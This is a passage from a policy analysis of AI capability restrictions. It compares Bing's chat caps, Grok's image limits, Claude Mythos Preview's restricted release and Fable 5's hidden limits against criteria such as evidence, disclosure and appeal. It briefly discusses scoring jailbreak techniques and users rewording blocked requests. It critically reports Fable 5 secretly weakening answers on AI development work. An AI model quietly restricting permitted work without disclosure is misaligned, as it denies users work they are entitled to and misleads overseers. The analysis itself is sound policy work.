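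Laws that use computing power as a threshold have the same gap. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, regardless of whether a company turns the model into a tax adviser or a romantic companion. Toh and Jain's scheme does take a system's purpose into account, and places the system in the highest tier that any of its characteristics calls for. But their list of sensitive fields, which includes biology, defence and financial markets, leaves out companionship.

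Developers usually have no written threshold for restricting these features and no written condition for ending a restriction. This may help explain why OpenAI could withhold both Voice Engine and adult mode without a published standard for their release.

### Criteria for judging a restriction

Commey offers a checklist for decisions about releasing a model's weights. The developer would write a memorandum that:

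- states the period the decision covers
- lists the groups it affects, such as skilled attackers, casual abusers and defenders
- estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release
- gives the evidence for how readily each group could turn access into harm or protection
- defines what would reopen the decision

Four events would trigger a review: the release of new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections. Commey adds that a defender-first window should depend on milestones such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered. Such milestones would have been useful for Project Glasswing, where the number of flaws found grew much faster than the number known to be fixed.

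The memorandum is mainly about who gets a model and when. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) deals more clearly with fairness and procedure. In it, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce 12 questions about the order against Anthropic. They wanted to know the factual basis for the order, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide.

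Most of the two sources' questions apply to message caps and image filters, though neither source was written for them. The table combines these questions with other proposals and marks which criteria are partly or wholly inferred.

| Criterion | What the decision-maker should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated harm and evidence | What could go wrong, and the tests or incidents that support the claim | Commey; Office of Rep. Liccardo |
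| People affected | Who would be safer, who would lose access and for how long | Commey |
| Substitutes | Whether people could get the same capability elsewhere | Commey; Office of Rep. Liccardo |
| Least restrictive means | Why a narrower limit or a quick repair wouldn't be enough | Partly inferred: Office of Rep. Liccardo asks only whether a voluntary fix came first |
| Disclosure to users | That a limit exists, and when it has changed an answer | Inferred from the dispute over Fable 5 |
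| Review date or release condition | What would end the restriction, and when someone will check | Commey; Office of Rep. Liccardo |
| Fair access | Why some people get the capability and others don't | Partly inferred: Toh and Jain would widen access as risk falls |
| Appeal | How someone can challenge a mistake, and who answers | Inferred: Office of Rep. Liccardo asks about a developer's chance to respond, not a user's |

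Hospitals or security teams dealing with an attack might need help that a hosted model refuses to give, and an ordinary appeal that takes two weeks would come too late. Commey suggests that a provider could set up an emergency mode for organisations it has already identified, authorise it for one case at a time, keep records that nobody can secretly alter and review its use afterwards.

For jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed more specific measures of harm. It would score each technique by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same narrow tasks. It would probably score high for ease of use, because it mostly involved asking the model to fix code. Adding the scores together could make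 a harmless technique look serious just because it is easy and well known. The gain over existing tools should probably count most, because the other scores hardly matter without it.

### Four restrictions compared

The next table applies the criteria to Microsoft's caps on Bing in 2023, the limits on Grok's image editing in January 2026, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the hidden limits on AI development work that Fable 5 had at launch. The judgements are inferences from the public record.

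| Criterion | Bing caps | Grok image limits | Mythos Preview | Fable 5's hidden limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm and evidence | Partly met: Microsoft saw problems from 15 questions but capped chats at five | Met, but only after mass abuse | Largely met: outside tests supported the main claim | Weak: Anthropic was unsure how serious the danger was |
| People affected | Partly met: the published figures left out many medium-length chats | Poor: the first step focused on users' payments more than on victims | Partly met: the plan favoured large defenders over volunteers | Poor: honest researchers couldn't tell whether it affected them |
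| Substitutes | Matter little, since the fault was Bing's own | Existed, but took more steps | None public in April; a restricted rival within weeks | Not shown: rivals had models of their own |
| Least restrictive means | Partly met: a higher cap might have worked | Not met by the paywall; better met by the ban on revealing edits | Plausible until narrower safeguards were ready | Not met: a visible fallback replaced it within days |
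| Disclosure to users | Met, and later improved with a turn counter | Partly met: the rules differed confusingly between products | Met | Not met: only the system card mentioned the limits |
| Review date or release condition | No fixed condition, but quick increases | None apparent | Partly met: better safeguards, with no published measure | None apparent |
| Fair access | Met: the same cap for all testers | Poor: paying users kept the feature | Disputed: security vendors gained an early lead | Poor: Anthropic kept full use of the model |
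| Appeal | No formal route apparent, but complaints influenced the cap | Victims turned to regulators and a court | No general route apparent in April | Impossible in practice, since users couldn't see a decision to challenge |

The criteria in this table shouldn't be added up into a total score, because they matter more in some cases than in others. Bing's caps had no formal appeal, but a tester who disliked them could start a new chat, and Microsoft raised the caps within days. Requiring a detailed memorandum and a hearing before such a small change would have left a faulty product running for longer. The limits on Mythos Preview could determine whether a hospital's software supplier found a flaw before a criminal did, so the lack of an appeal was much more serious in that case.

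The June order against Fable does poorly by the same criteria. Commerce named a harm but published little evidence, apparently didn't say in advance what would end the restriction, and took the models from American defenders along with everyone else. Classified files may contain good reasons, but an independent body with security clearance could have checked them and told the public whether they supported an order that broad.

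The four cases also suggest that one body needn't decide everything. Commey argues that laboratories, API providers, business customers and regulators control different choices and need different evidence. Microsoft was well placed to choose a message limit because it could see the conversations and easily correct a mistake. Leaving X alone to decide how much protection the feature's victims deserved was a poor arrangement, since they weren't its customers and it profited from the feature. The developer of a model like Mythos Preview can describe the danger but has a commercial interest in the answer, so outside tests matter most for such models.

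### When the criteria conflict

Disclosing a limit can help people evade it, as the dispute over Fable's hidden limits showed. A developer can usually announce the limit and keep only its exact triggers secret. OpenAI reviews an account's activity across several conversations, which can reveal someone who keeps rewording a blocked request.

Since the public can't check secret triggers, an outside evaluator could examine the classifier in confidence and publish how often it blocks legitimate work. A developer may also be justified in not alerting a particular account holder while it investigates a suspected crime, but that wouldn't justify secretly weakening answers for a whole field of research.

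Evidence of harm can also be hard to make public. A developer can't publish an unfixed software flaw to prove that its model is dangerous, and the government's hacking tests are classified. If the threshold is secret too, a company might not know that its model has crossed it until officials object. The executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers, which would help companies, but customers who lose access would still have to trust the decision.

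Fair access can conflict with privacy. A developer can limit a feature more precisely when it knows more about its users, so a narrow restriction often requires identity checks and stored conversations. Anthropic has acknowledged that storing Fable users' data for 30 days has a real downside with customers. A person who won't provide identification may prefer a limit that applies to everyone, even though it blocks more legitimate work.

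Speed is the hardest thing to reconcile with a fair procedure. If a jailbreak were helping criminals shut down a power grid, nobody would want officials to wait for a 30-day consultation. But an emergency power with no time limit can outlast the emergency, and a company given 90 minutes can't properly contest the facts. One compromise would let the government suspend a product immediately, but the order would lapse after a few days unless an independent panel reviewed the evidence and heard from the developer. The panel could also require officials to specify what fix would be sufficient. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have known within a week of 12 June what it had to fix, or Commerce would have had to let Fable back on the market.
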